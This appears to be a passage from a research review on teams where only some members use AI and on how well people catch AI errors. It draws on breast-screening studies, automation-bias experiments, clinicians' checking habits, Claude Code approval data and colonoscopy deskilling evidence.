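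The two experiments complement each other. The Shanghai study randomised access to AI instead of letting people choose. The Tsinghua teams chose how to divide up their AI use, but their results are not firm evidence that the division caused better work.

### Does AI make colleagues more alike?

Other research supports one step of the Shanghai explanation, that people who use the same AI tend to produce similar work. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked people working separately to write short stories or suggest scientific hypotheses, with or without AI. One task asked why stars might be disappearing from the night sky. The paper's three sample answers from people were an artist erasing an illusion, a passing cloud and energy-stealing aliens, while its three from the AI all involved dark matter.

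They then calculated how varied a population's work would be if a share $x$ of its members used AI:

$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_{NN} + x^2 D_{UU} + 2x(1-x)D_{UN}.$$

Here $D_{NN}$ is the average difference between the work of two non-users, $D_{UU}$ between that of two users, and $D_{UN}$ between that of a user and a non-user. The weight on the last term, $2x(1-x)$, is the share of mixed pairs in a large group. Variety is therefore greatest at partial adoption only if the work of a user and a non-user differs more, on average, than the work of two users and also more than the work of two non-users.

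When all AI users had the same model, variety generally fell as more people adopted AI. When the AI drew on five models and a range of personas, variety fell less and in several cases was highest at partial adoption. The results for the Shanghai pairs resemble the single-model case. Mixed pairs differed clearly more than pairs in which both members used AI, but not detectably more than pairs without AI.

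How people use AI also seems to matter, though the evidence conflicts. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that the range of metaphors people wrote narrowed when AI supplied the ideas, but largely did not when AI refined people's own ideas. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, AI supplied the ideas and people wrote the final answers. These people's hypotheses were more varied than those of people working without AI, but their stories were slightly less varied. So a user's work may remain quite different from a colleague's, depending on the task and on what the user asks the AI to do.

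AI can also reduce differences between professions. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, who developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but with AI both groups proposed a more balanced mixture. This may help a company develop products, but it might weaken review if each specialist used to notice problems that the other overlooked. In each pair, either both partners had AI or neither did, so the experiment cannot show whether giving it to only one would preserve the difference between their proposals.

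Mixing people and AI can help even when nobody uses AI as a tool. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups that combined human and AI players found good solutions faster than groups made up only of people or only of AIs. Groups that combined two different AI models also benefited, but performed less well than those that included people. This supports combining different ways of thinking, but provides little evidence about colleagues who must check one another's work.

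### Better work and caught errors

The Shanghai and Tsinghua experiments graded finished work and did not count the errors that teams caught. A press release could earn a high grade for its style and ideas even if it misstated the battery life of the glasses. The experiments therefore provide evidence about quality and weaker evidence about disagreement, but not yet evidence about oversight. The partners also wrote the text together, so neither independently reviewed the other's work.

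Testing oversight would require planting errors in the AI's suggestions and comparing how many reach the final text when neither, one or both partners have AI. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) used part of this design by controlling whether an AI assistant gave a team helpful or unhelpful hints, but the whole team received them. Sending the hints to only one member, or only to the leader, would come much closer to testing uneven adoption. None of the 2026 experiments described here does this or repeats the Shanghai study.

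Some experiments measure how teams handle an AI that is wrong or poorly informed. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Teams that were right at first adopted a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of cases. Teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities to benefit from correct advice, but that rate rose to 64.5% when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer. A mixed team might face a similar problem if the user's AI confirms the non-user's mistake, because the AI and the non-user would look like independent sources.

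Adding an AI can also fail to improve a team's decisions when the AI has incomplete information. The University of Mannheim's *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* reports that teams with an AI made better decisions than human-only teams when the AI had all the relevant information, but not when it had only part of it. When the AI had only part of the information, team members distrusted it more and used the information it gave them less effectively.

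*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports the closest 2026 experiment to giving only one team member AI. It studied 24 groups in South Korea, each with three members in senior roles and one in a junior role. In one condition, only the junior member could send private messages to an AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own, mixed with counterarguments it had generated. Junior members contributed more in this condition but felt less safe speaking up and were less satisfied, partly because the seniors dismissed the messages as coming from a machine. When the AI posted only its own counterarguments, juniors felt less marginalised and more satisfied.

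Across all conditions, including the one without AI, 80% of final decisions matched what the seniors wanted. Lee and Lee did not measure whether those decisions were right, but their result suggests that a junior colleague who spots an error, with or without AI, may be unable to get it corrected.

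## What happened when paired radiologists could each choose whether to use AI?

PRAIM, a study of German breast screening, let each radiologist in a pair decide whether to use AI for each examination. Pairs in which at least one radiologist used AI found more cancers than pairs in which neither did, without recalling more women for further tests. For more than 150,000 women, only one of the two radiologists used AI. The study combines these women's results with those from pairs in which both radiologists used AI, so it does not show which kind of pair did better.

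Breast screening is a good place to study oversight because doctors often learn later whether they read a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) correctly. Many European programmes also have two people check every case, a practice called double reading. In Germany, two radiologists independently examine four images of each woman. If either sees something suspicious, both readers and at least one head radiologist discuss the case at a consensus conference. If they remain suspicious, they recall the woman for more tests. British programmes call a similar step arbitration.

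A cancer can therefore be missed if neither reader flags it, which is the joint miss calculated earlier, or if one reader flags it and the conference dismisses it.

### How PRAIM worked

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Software from the German company Vara assessed every woman's images, but radiologists saw its results only if they used Vara's viewer. A radiologist who used the ordinary viewer did not learn what the AI had shown their partner.

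Neither reader used the AI viewer for 201,079 women (44%), one did for 152,970 (33%) and both did for 107,769 (23%). Overall, radiologists used AI for about 40% of readings. If partners had chosen independently at that rate, exactly one reader would have used AI for about 48% of women. The actual share was 33%, so partners tended to make the same choice, perhaps because they followed the same habits at their site or reacted to the same information about a case.

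The viewer helped radiologists in two ways. It tagged examinations that looked clearly harmless as "normal" in the worklist before anyone had read them. It also had a "safety net" for examinations that the AI rated highly suspicious. The safety net activated only after the radiologist had judged the images unsuspicious. It then marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider, and the radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion. This order preserves the radiologist's own first judgement, whereas the "normal" tag can influence it.

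### What the readers found

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that pairs of radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two used AI and 5.7 when neither did. This is a 17.6% increase (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The pairs recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 when at least one radiologist used AI and 38.3 when neither did, a difference that could be due to chance.

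Much of the gain probably came from the safety net. The AI rated 3,959 examinations in the AI group as suspicious enough to trigger its alert, but the alert appeared for only 2,233 because the radiologist had already found the rest suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the estimated gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although in a mixed pair the other reader might have flagged some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and how often they were right can be known only from later follow-up.

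The "normal" tag is a more likely source of automation bias. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag and 30 seconds on those where the AI made no confident prediction. In the AI group, they still found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. When neither reader used AI, they found 25 among 107,164 examinations that the AI would have tagged normal, or 2.3 per 10,000.

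If the tag caused the whole difference, it led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after safety-net alerts. But the numbers are small, and the comparison doesn't adjust for differences between readers. The two groups also sent almost the same share of these examinations to the conference (5.2% and 5.1%), so the AI users had not simply stopped questioning the tag.

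### How uneven use changed the way people read

Some radiologists developed a routine that the researchers had not expected. They used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged "normal", which it could list one after another for fast reading, and then switched to their old software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues learned about this from feedback sessions during the study.

The radiologists had practical reasons. The consensus conference is easier when everyone can see the marks each reader made on the images, but the AI viewer and the old software did not exchange these marks reliably. A radiologist whose colleagues used the old software could therefore make the conference easier by using it too. This mattered most for suspicious cases, which were more likely to reach the conference. For much of the study, the AI viewer also lacked a feature that enlarges all four images together,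 which is useful for examining a suspicious area.

As a result, the safety net did not cover some of the cases it was built for. Neither reader used the AI viewer for 3,140 examinations that were suspicious enough to trigger it, so neither could receive the alert. Some of these examinations went to radiologists who rarely used AI, so we can't tell how many alerts the switching itself prevented. Like many workarounds in hospital record systems, the routine saved each person trouble but bypassed a safety check.

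The example also shows how a non-user can affect a colleague's use of AI without objecting to it or discussing it. The colleague still uses AI, but mainly for easy cases. An employer who counted how often each radiologist opened the AI viewer would see regular use and might assume that the safety net also covered the difficult cases.

The switching also makes it harder to distinguish users from non-users. A radiologist who moved an examination to the old software after seeing the worklist already knew that the AI had not tagged it normal. Knowing this could have made them more careful, so some of the readings "without AI" may have benefited from the AI.

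### How the researchers corrected for the switching

Because of this routine, the AI group contained more easy cases. The AI rated 59.4% of examinations in that group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the group without AI. A simple comparison of cancers found would therefore make AI look less useful than it was.

Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan and used overlap weighting. They first estimated each examination's propensity score, $e$, which is the probability that it would end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the AI rated it normal. They then weighted examinations in the AI group by $1-e$ and those in the other group by $e$.

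For example, suppose a pair uses AI for 90 of 100 "normal" examinations and 30 of 100 others. The 90 normal examinations read with AI get a weight of 0.1 each, and the 10 read without it get 0.9 each, so both sets have a total weight of 9. Among the others, the 30 read with AI get 0.7 each and the 70 read without it get 0.3 each, so both sets have a total weight of 21. After weighting, the examinations read with AI and those read without it have the same mix of normal and other examinations.

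| Per 1,000 women | At least one reader used AI | Neither used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before weighting | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before weighting | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The weighting increased the estimated gain in cancer detection and reversed the difference in recalls. The claim that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the weighting.

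Three checks support the adjustment. Simulations showed that the method could correct the bias, and several alternative analyses gave similar results. The researchers also tested it on a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect, and estimated a difference of 0.8%. However, the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain.

The method also gives very little weight to pairs that almost always or almost never used AI, because their examinations have few counterparts in the other group. The estimate therefore mainly reflects radiologists who used AI for some examinations and not others. These are light users in this report's terms, although PRAIM set no cut-off. The estimate is less informative about heavy users and people who refuse AI altogether.

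### Mixed pairs and pairs with two users

Of the women in the AI group, 59% had a mixed pair and 41% had two AI users. The published results do not separate them, and either type of pair could plausibly do better. One user is enough to bring a safety-net alert to the pair's attention, since either reader can send a case to the conference. A second user might accept an alert that the first rejected. But in a mixed pair, one reader has not opened the case in the AI viewer, which could help when the AI wrongly tags a cancer as normal. The anonymised data are public, so other researchers may be able to compare the two, though they would face the same problem of selective use.

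PRAIM also did not assign AI at random, and the vendor, Vara, had a stake in the result. Vara's *PRAIM* identifies the study's second author, Stefan Bunk, as the company's chief technology officer.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, either. About 0.6 of the extra 1.0 cancers per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have become dangerous. The estimated increase in invasive cancers was 0.4 per 1,000 and could be due to chance. A better test is whether fewer women develop interval cancers, which appear between screenings after a negative result. Eisemann and colleagues left that to a follow-up after two to three years.

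### Trials that decide who sees the AI

A Swedish trial called MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading, has already measured interval cancers. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each woman's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images of women who scored 1 to 9, and two read the images of those who scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

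The final results, published in January 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (HealthDay, 2026). This established that AI-supported screening was no worse by the trial's standard, but did not establish that it prevents 12% of interval cancers. Readings fell from 109,692 to 61,248 with AI, according to ScienceBlog. The AI group had about 53,000 women, so only about 15% of them had a second reader.

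MASAI therefore mostly compared one radiologist who used AI with two who did not. It had no mixed pairs, but it provides strong evidence that a screening programme can give every reader AI and remove most second readings without missing more cancers overall.

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, radiologists could not see the AI's opinion during the first readings. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI independently assess 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. If any of the three found something suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case while viewing the AI's score and markings.

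The two radiologists and the AI all assessed each woman, so the researchers could compare different combinations on the same cases. Of the cancers that the study eventually confirmed, the AI alone flagged 246, the two radiologists flagged 250, the first radiologist and the AI flagged 261, and all three together flagged 269. The AI therefore caught 19 cancers that both radiologists missed, while the radiologists caught 23 that the AI missed. The second radiologist caught only 8 that both the first radiologist and the AI missed. These figures exclude cancers that all three missed.

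*AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*, by Brancato, Magni and colleagues, describes an Italian experiment that compared showing radiologists the AI's opinion with keeping it separate. In the experiment, 26 radiologists read 150 mammograms without AI and then, at least 15 days later, with it. Seeing the AI's markings raised their average sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, from 69.2% to 84.5%. Two radiologists without AI would together have caught 87.4%, and one radiologist plus an independent AI 91.8%. The researchers calculated the results for pairs by counting a cancer as caught if either member flagged it, so there was no discussion in which a pair could have dismissed it.

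These averages imply a correlation of about 0.15 between two radiologists' misses and about 0.18 between a radiologist's misses and the AI's. The AI's misses were therefore roughly as independent of a radiologist's as another radiologist's were. Pairing a radiologist with the AI worked better than pairing two radiologists mainly because the AI caught 83.3% of cancers, more than the average radiologist.

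Brancato and colleagues did not test mixed pairs, but the same figures allow a rough estimate. If the correlation between the two radiologists' misses were again 0.15, a pair in which only one saw the AI's markings would catch about 93% of cancers, and a pair in which both saw them would catch about 96%. But if seeing the same markings raised the second pair's correlation above about 0.37, the mixed pair would catch more. None of these studies measured the correlation when both radiologists see the markings.

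### What happens to findings that only the AI made

Even if a pair flags more cancers, the radiologists at the consensus discussion may dismiss the extra ones. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports how radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD study handled cases at this discussion. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Who flagged the case | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 100 flagged cases |
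|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.2 |

Radiologists recalled cases flagged only by the AI about a third as often as cases flagged only by one colleague. Yet recalled women were much more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them. The radiologists seem to have required stronger evidence to act on a flag from the AI than on one from a colleague. They may have selected well and missed few cancers, or dismissed many. Following up the women they didn't recall would help to settle this.

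A Scottish study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), produced very similar figures. Radiologists saw the AI's results only after ordinary double reading had finished. They then reviewed 1,345 cases that only the AI had flagged for recall. They recalled 55 women (4.1%), of whom 11 (20%) had cancer. They spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the reviews. The most common reason for dismissing the AI's finding, in 53.6% of dismissed cases, was that there was no notable change from earlier mammograms.

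This arrangement protects the two readers from automation bias while using the AI to catch what they missed. However, it requires a third review, and the long-term results for the dismissed cases are not yet known.

A British study could check some dismissals because it used old mammograms from women whose later health was known. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the original second reader with Google's AI. They asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate 8,732 cases from the AI-assisted and all-human versions. Google employed some of the researchers.

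Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together flagged 32.4% of the cancers that would later appear between screenings, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. Arbitrators then removed most of the AI's advantage, leaving 8.8% flagged with AI and 5.9% without it. The final result with AI was still no worse than ordinary double reading.

The arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where the woman had cancer or later developed it. Not all of these were obvious mistakes, because in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place, and in another 20 it had marked the right place along with other, misleading ones. The arbitrators also correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. They rejected about 25 false alarms for every cancer they wrongly dismissed, which makes the exceptions hard to recognise.

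Replacing the second reader with AI reduced the number of initial human readings by 46%, after allowing for cases the AI couldn't process, but it increased the number of arbitrations. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. At the other centre, which arbitrated every proposed recall, they rose by 22%.

An AI that flags too much could make this worse. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the same AI in the background at two London screening services. It initially flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set the AI's threshold using images from 2016 and had to adjust it after about two weeks. In a live programme, colleagues might have learned to dismiss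 the AI's findings before anyone corrected the threshold.

### When the AI misses the cancer

Radiologists can also trust the AI too much when it marks nothing. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced readers from the British screening programme examined 60 mammograms twice, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately chose many cases in which the AI was wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14.

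On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also paused to look at fewer points per second. By contrast, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports an experiment in which radiologists found cancers more accurately with AI support, while spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI has marked the right area, but it leaves less attention for a cancer elsewhere.

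When the AI raised false alarms, readers in Taib's study correctly cleared 39% of the cases with AI, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose images had three AI marks with suspicion scores of 10% or 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

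Both changes could partly reflect a general reluctance to recall women in the second round, so the absence of AI flags may not explain the whole 32-point drop. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) notes that the readers had little experience with AI. The test also contained far more AI misses than ordinary screening would. The AI missed 14 of the test's 40 cancers, compared with 23 of the 269 cancers found in ScreenTrustCAD.

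A second reader who sees the same AI output does not necessarily correct the errors it leads the first reader to make. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports a study in which three radiologists double-read the exams of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, and held consensus discussions. They did this first without AI and later with it available at every stage. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had previously caught and caught 16 they had previously missed, so their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. They also recalled far fewer healthy women, and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The AI's threshold suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and it seems to have made the radiologists less willing to recall women in this study, where cancer was common.

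A partner who has not seen the AI's output should be most useful when the AI misses a cancer. Taib's figures suggest that a reader misses about 29% of such cancers without AI and 61% with it. If partners' misses were independent, both readers would miss 8% of these cancers when neither used AI, 18% when one did and 37% when both did. The true figures would probably be higher, because some cancers are hard for anyone to see. These percentages apply only to cancers that the AI misses, so two AI users may still catch more cancers overall.

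The partner must then convince the conference. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists at that stage could see the AI's opinion. They recalled 38.6% of women flagged by one radiologist and the AI, but only 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist alone. It is reasonable to give weight to the AI's agreement, since the women it also flagged were much more likely to have cancer. But a cancer that the AI misses and only one radiologist sees falls into the group that the conference usually dismisses.

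## Do heavy users check AI output less carefully than light users?

Heavy users may well check AI output less carefully than light users, but none of the studies described here gave both groups the same output and counted the errors each missed. The evidence suggests that people check less when they trust a tool more and when they have just approved a long run of harmless suggestions. Heavy users are likely to trust the tool more and to have approved such runs. This evidence concerns only individuals and doesn't compare teams that mix heavy and light users with teams whose members use AI about equally.

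### Use, trust and expertise

How much people use AI, how much they trust it and how well they know their work are different things. A junior doctor may draft every letter with a chatbot and reread each one suspiciously, while a senior colleague who uses it twice a month accepts its drafts without checking them.

Expertise also depends on the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's tool for writing and running software. The study would count a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust as a beginner. It would count an accountant who has never used Python, but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce, as an expert.

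Heavy users can be more or less expert than light users. In a Romanian hospital, regular AI users averaged 7 years of professional experience, while their colleagues averaged 16. But in Claude Code, people who knew the task well delegated more of it. An expert's typical instruction led to about 12 actions by the AI, compared with 5 for a novice's. Researchers who compare heavy and light users without accounting for expertise could therefore blame AI for mistakes caused by inexperience, or credit it with the skill of experts.

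### What hospital staff say they check

The Romanian figures come from a survey of 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists in Timișoara (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*). Of these, 56 (44.4%) were regular users, meaning they used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. This is a low threshold for heavy use, and the median regular user spent only 2.4 hours a week with the tools.

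Regular users said they checked an average of 70% of AI outputs line by line before adding them to the record, and 64% had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. Those who trusted AI's accuracy more reported checking less, with a rank correlation of −0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1 (95% confidence interval −0.53 to −0.06). This correlation is modest and leaves about nine-tenths of the variation in how people ranked on checking unexplained.

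People who trust AI may check its output less, and their trust may then persist because they find few errors. Users who had encountered a clinically relevant error reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% among those who had not. The first group may have become more careful after finding an error, or they may have found one because they were already careful. In the second case, some users in the other group had probably overlooked an error.

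Stoiacovici and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the unchecked 30% reflects complacency or sensible selective checking. Users may, for example, read a medication list word by word but skim a translated leaflet. They were also wary of the tools. They rated AI's accuracy at only 44 out of 100, and 73% worried about factual errors, compared with 77% of non-users.

The survey covered one centre, fewer than half of the invited staff replied, and people may overstate how much they check. More importantly, only regular users answered the questions about checking, so there are no figures for the 23 occasional users, who were counted among the 70 non-users. The researchers also did not report whether checking declined with hours of use among the 56 regular users. The survey links trust to less checking, but it does not show whether heavy users check less than light users.

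Trust in AI can also make people more confident without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. They gave varied reasons for changing their rating of an image, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) also heard about over-reliance and less critical review in 19 interviews about cancer care for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, although interviews can't establish how common these problems are.

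### What programmers approve and interrupt

Records of Claude Code use are more reliable than people's own estimates of what they did. The tool reads files, edits code and runs commands. When Anthropic studied its use in February 2026, the default settings required users to approve each action. Users could instead turn on automatic approval for all actions and interrupt the tool if something looked wrong.

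The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the tool approve every action in about 20% of sessions, while users who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the AI more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the AI does after one instruction.

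In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which The Greek Courier republished, Anthropic interprets the pattern as experienced users changing how they monitor the AI. A beginner who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the AI work and steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic adds that part of the increase may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences as they get to know the tool. Another possible interpretation is that experienced users become complacent and stop examining individual actions.

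The switch to automatic approval could explain the whole rise in interruptions, so the rise does not show that experienced users watch more closely. Suppose that users at every level of experience interrupt 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in manual ones, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. If 20% of sessions are automatic, users interrupt 5% of all turns (0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1%). If 40% are automatic, they interrupt 9%.

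Many interruptions also had little to do with catching errors. Users stopped Claude to provide missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In other cases, they had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they wanted.

Anthropic's later study of expertise lends some support to its interpretation. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. People who can recover from mistakes may reasonably let the AI do more between checks. But Claude rated each user's expertise, partly by what they asked it to verify and whether they corrected it, so careful checkers were more likely to be rated as experts.

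To distinguish complacency from selective monitoring, researchers would need to know how many harmful or mistaken actions the AI attempted and what share users stopped. That share should fall with experience if users become complacent, whereas users who monitor selectively should still catch serious errors and let only trivial ones through. Researchers would also need to follow the same people over time, because users who distrust the tool may stop using it long before their 750th session. The most direct test would be to plant errors deliberately and record which ones users catch.

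### Approving one prompt after another

Anthropic has since run a test with seeded errors, though it did not compare new and experienced users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Programmers may be reviewing important decisions more closely, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

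In one test, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks, and at some point the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Clinicians similarly come to override hospital alerts that are usually unhelpful.

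This decline happened within a single session, so it shows the effect of repetition rather than of months of use. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, where mistakes would not damage their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to support a product change. Still, light users may be careless too, since most testers missed the dangerous command even early in the session, when they had seen few requests.

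Anthropic's automated check, which became the default for many customers in August 2026, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused 6 of the 116 that it allowed. By the formula given earlier, the correlation between the testers' misses and the automated check's was about 0.09, so their misses were nearly independent. But the testers caught so few commands that adding them to the automated check would have reduced the share of missed commands only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

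The new default also makes it harder to study heavy users. Users used to choose automatic approval themselves, so it gave some indication of their trust. Now it often reflects the company's choice.

### Does expertise protect people from wrong advice?

Knowing the work well offers some protection against a mistaken AI, but less than a common measure suggests. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues showed 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums. Participants decided whether each ear was normal, was acutely infected or had fluid behind the eardrum. They then saw the same photographs in a different order, each with what looked like an AI's diagnosis. One of the researchers had made up these diagnoses, which were right for 18 photographs and wrong for three.

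The researchers summarised susceptibility as an automation bias ratio, and they describe advice as misleading when the ratio exceeds 1. The ratio was 1.4 among students and 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years' experience, and they concluded that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced group.

The study's own counts suggest otherwise. After seeing wrong advice, participants across all experience levels changed a correct diagnosis of one of the three photographs to a wrong one 174 times and kept the correct one 148 times. Dividing 174 by 148 gives the published overall ratio of 1.2. The ratio of 0.9 for the most experienced doctors therefore means that they abandoned nearly half of their correct diagnoses.

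| Clinical experience | Automation bias ratio | Correct diagnoses abandoned (calculated from the ratio) | Accuracy on the three photographs without AI | Accuracy with wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 1.4 | 58% | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 1.2 | 55% | 40% | 24% |
| 6–10 years | 1.1 | 52% | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 0.9 | 47% | 56% | 36% |

The most experienced doctors remained the most accurate, but their accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, slightly more than the students' did. People sometimes change their minds on a second look regardless of advice, but when the advice was right, participants abandoned only 9% of their correct diagnoses. Part of the difference may be because the three photographs with wrong advice were harder, and three is a small sample.

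Radiologists show a similar pattern. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in Milan in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. They read them first without AI, then with AI, and then with AI plus heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced it. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the AI's advice came first, the least experienced radiologists followed the altered advice in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. With heatmaps, the figure for the least experienced fell to 20.0%, while the most experienced still made a biased decision in about one case in six.

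Juniors made 25 biased decisions out of 60 and seniors made 18, but there were only two radiologists at each level of experience. Heatmaps always came last, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. When radiologists read the images before seeing the AI's recommendation, they still changed a correct reading to match the wrong advice in 33.9% of cases, barely below the 36.1% misled when the advice came first. Forming an opinion first may therefore help less than hoped.

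*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Wrong suggestions affected inexperienced readers substantially more, with their share of correct ratings falling from 79.7% to 19.8%, compared with a fall from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. However, the suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than with a tool in ordinary use.

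The problem may apply as much to human advice as to AI advice. In another experiment Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A non-user who distrusts AI could therefore still be misled by a confident colleague who repeats an AI's incorrect advice.

All these experiments measured expertise in the clinical task. They did not test whether people who use AI more are easier to mislead, and a heavy user could be a student or a senior specialist.

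### Does regular use erode unaided skill?

A heavy user might check conscientiously and still miss errors because they are out of practice at working without help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. Late in 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, but it was switched on only on some days.

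The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were somewhat younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The decline persisted after adjustment for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Detection of advanced adenomas, which matter most for cancer, barely changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani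 of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

In comments reported by The Hospitalist, the researchers said that most of the doctors found fewer adenomas and that the decline was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates. They took this as a sign that even skilled doctors are affected. But if a centre's first three months were unusually good, its detection rate would probably have fallen back to its usual level anyway.

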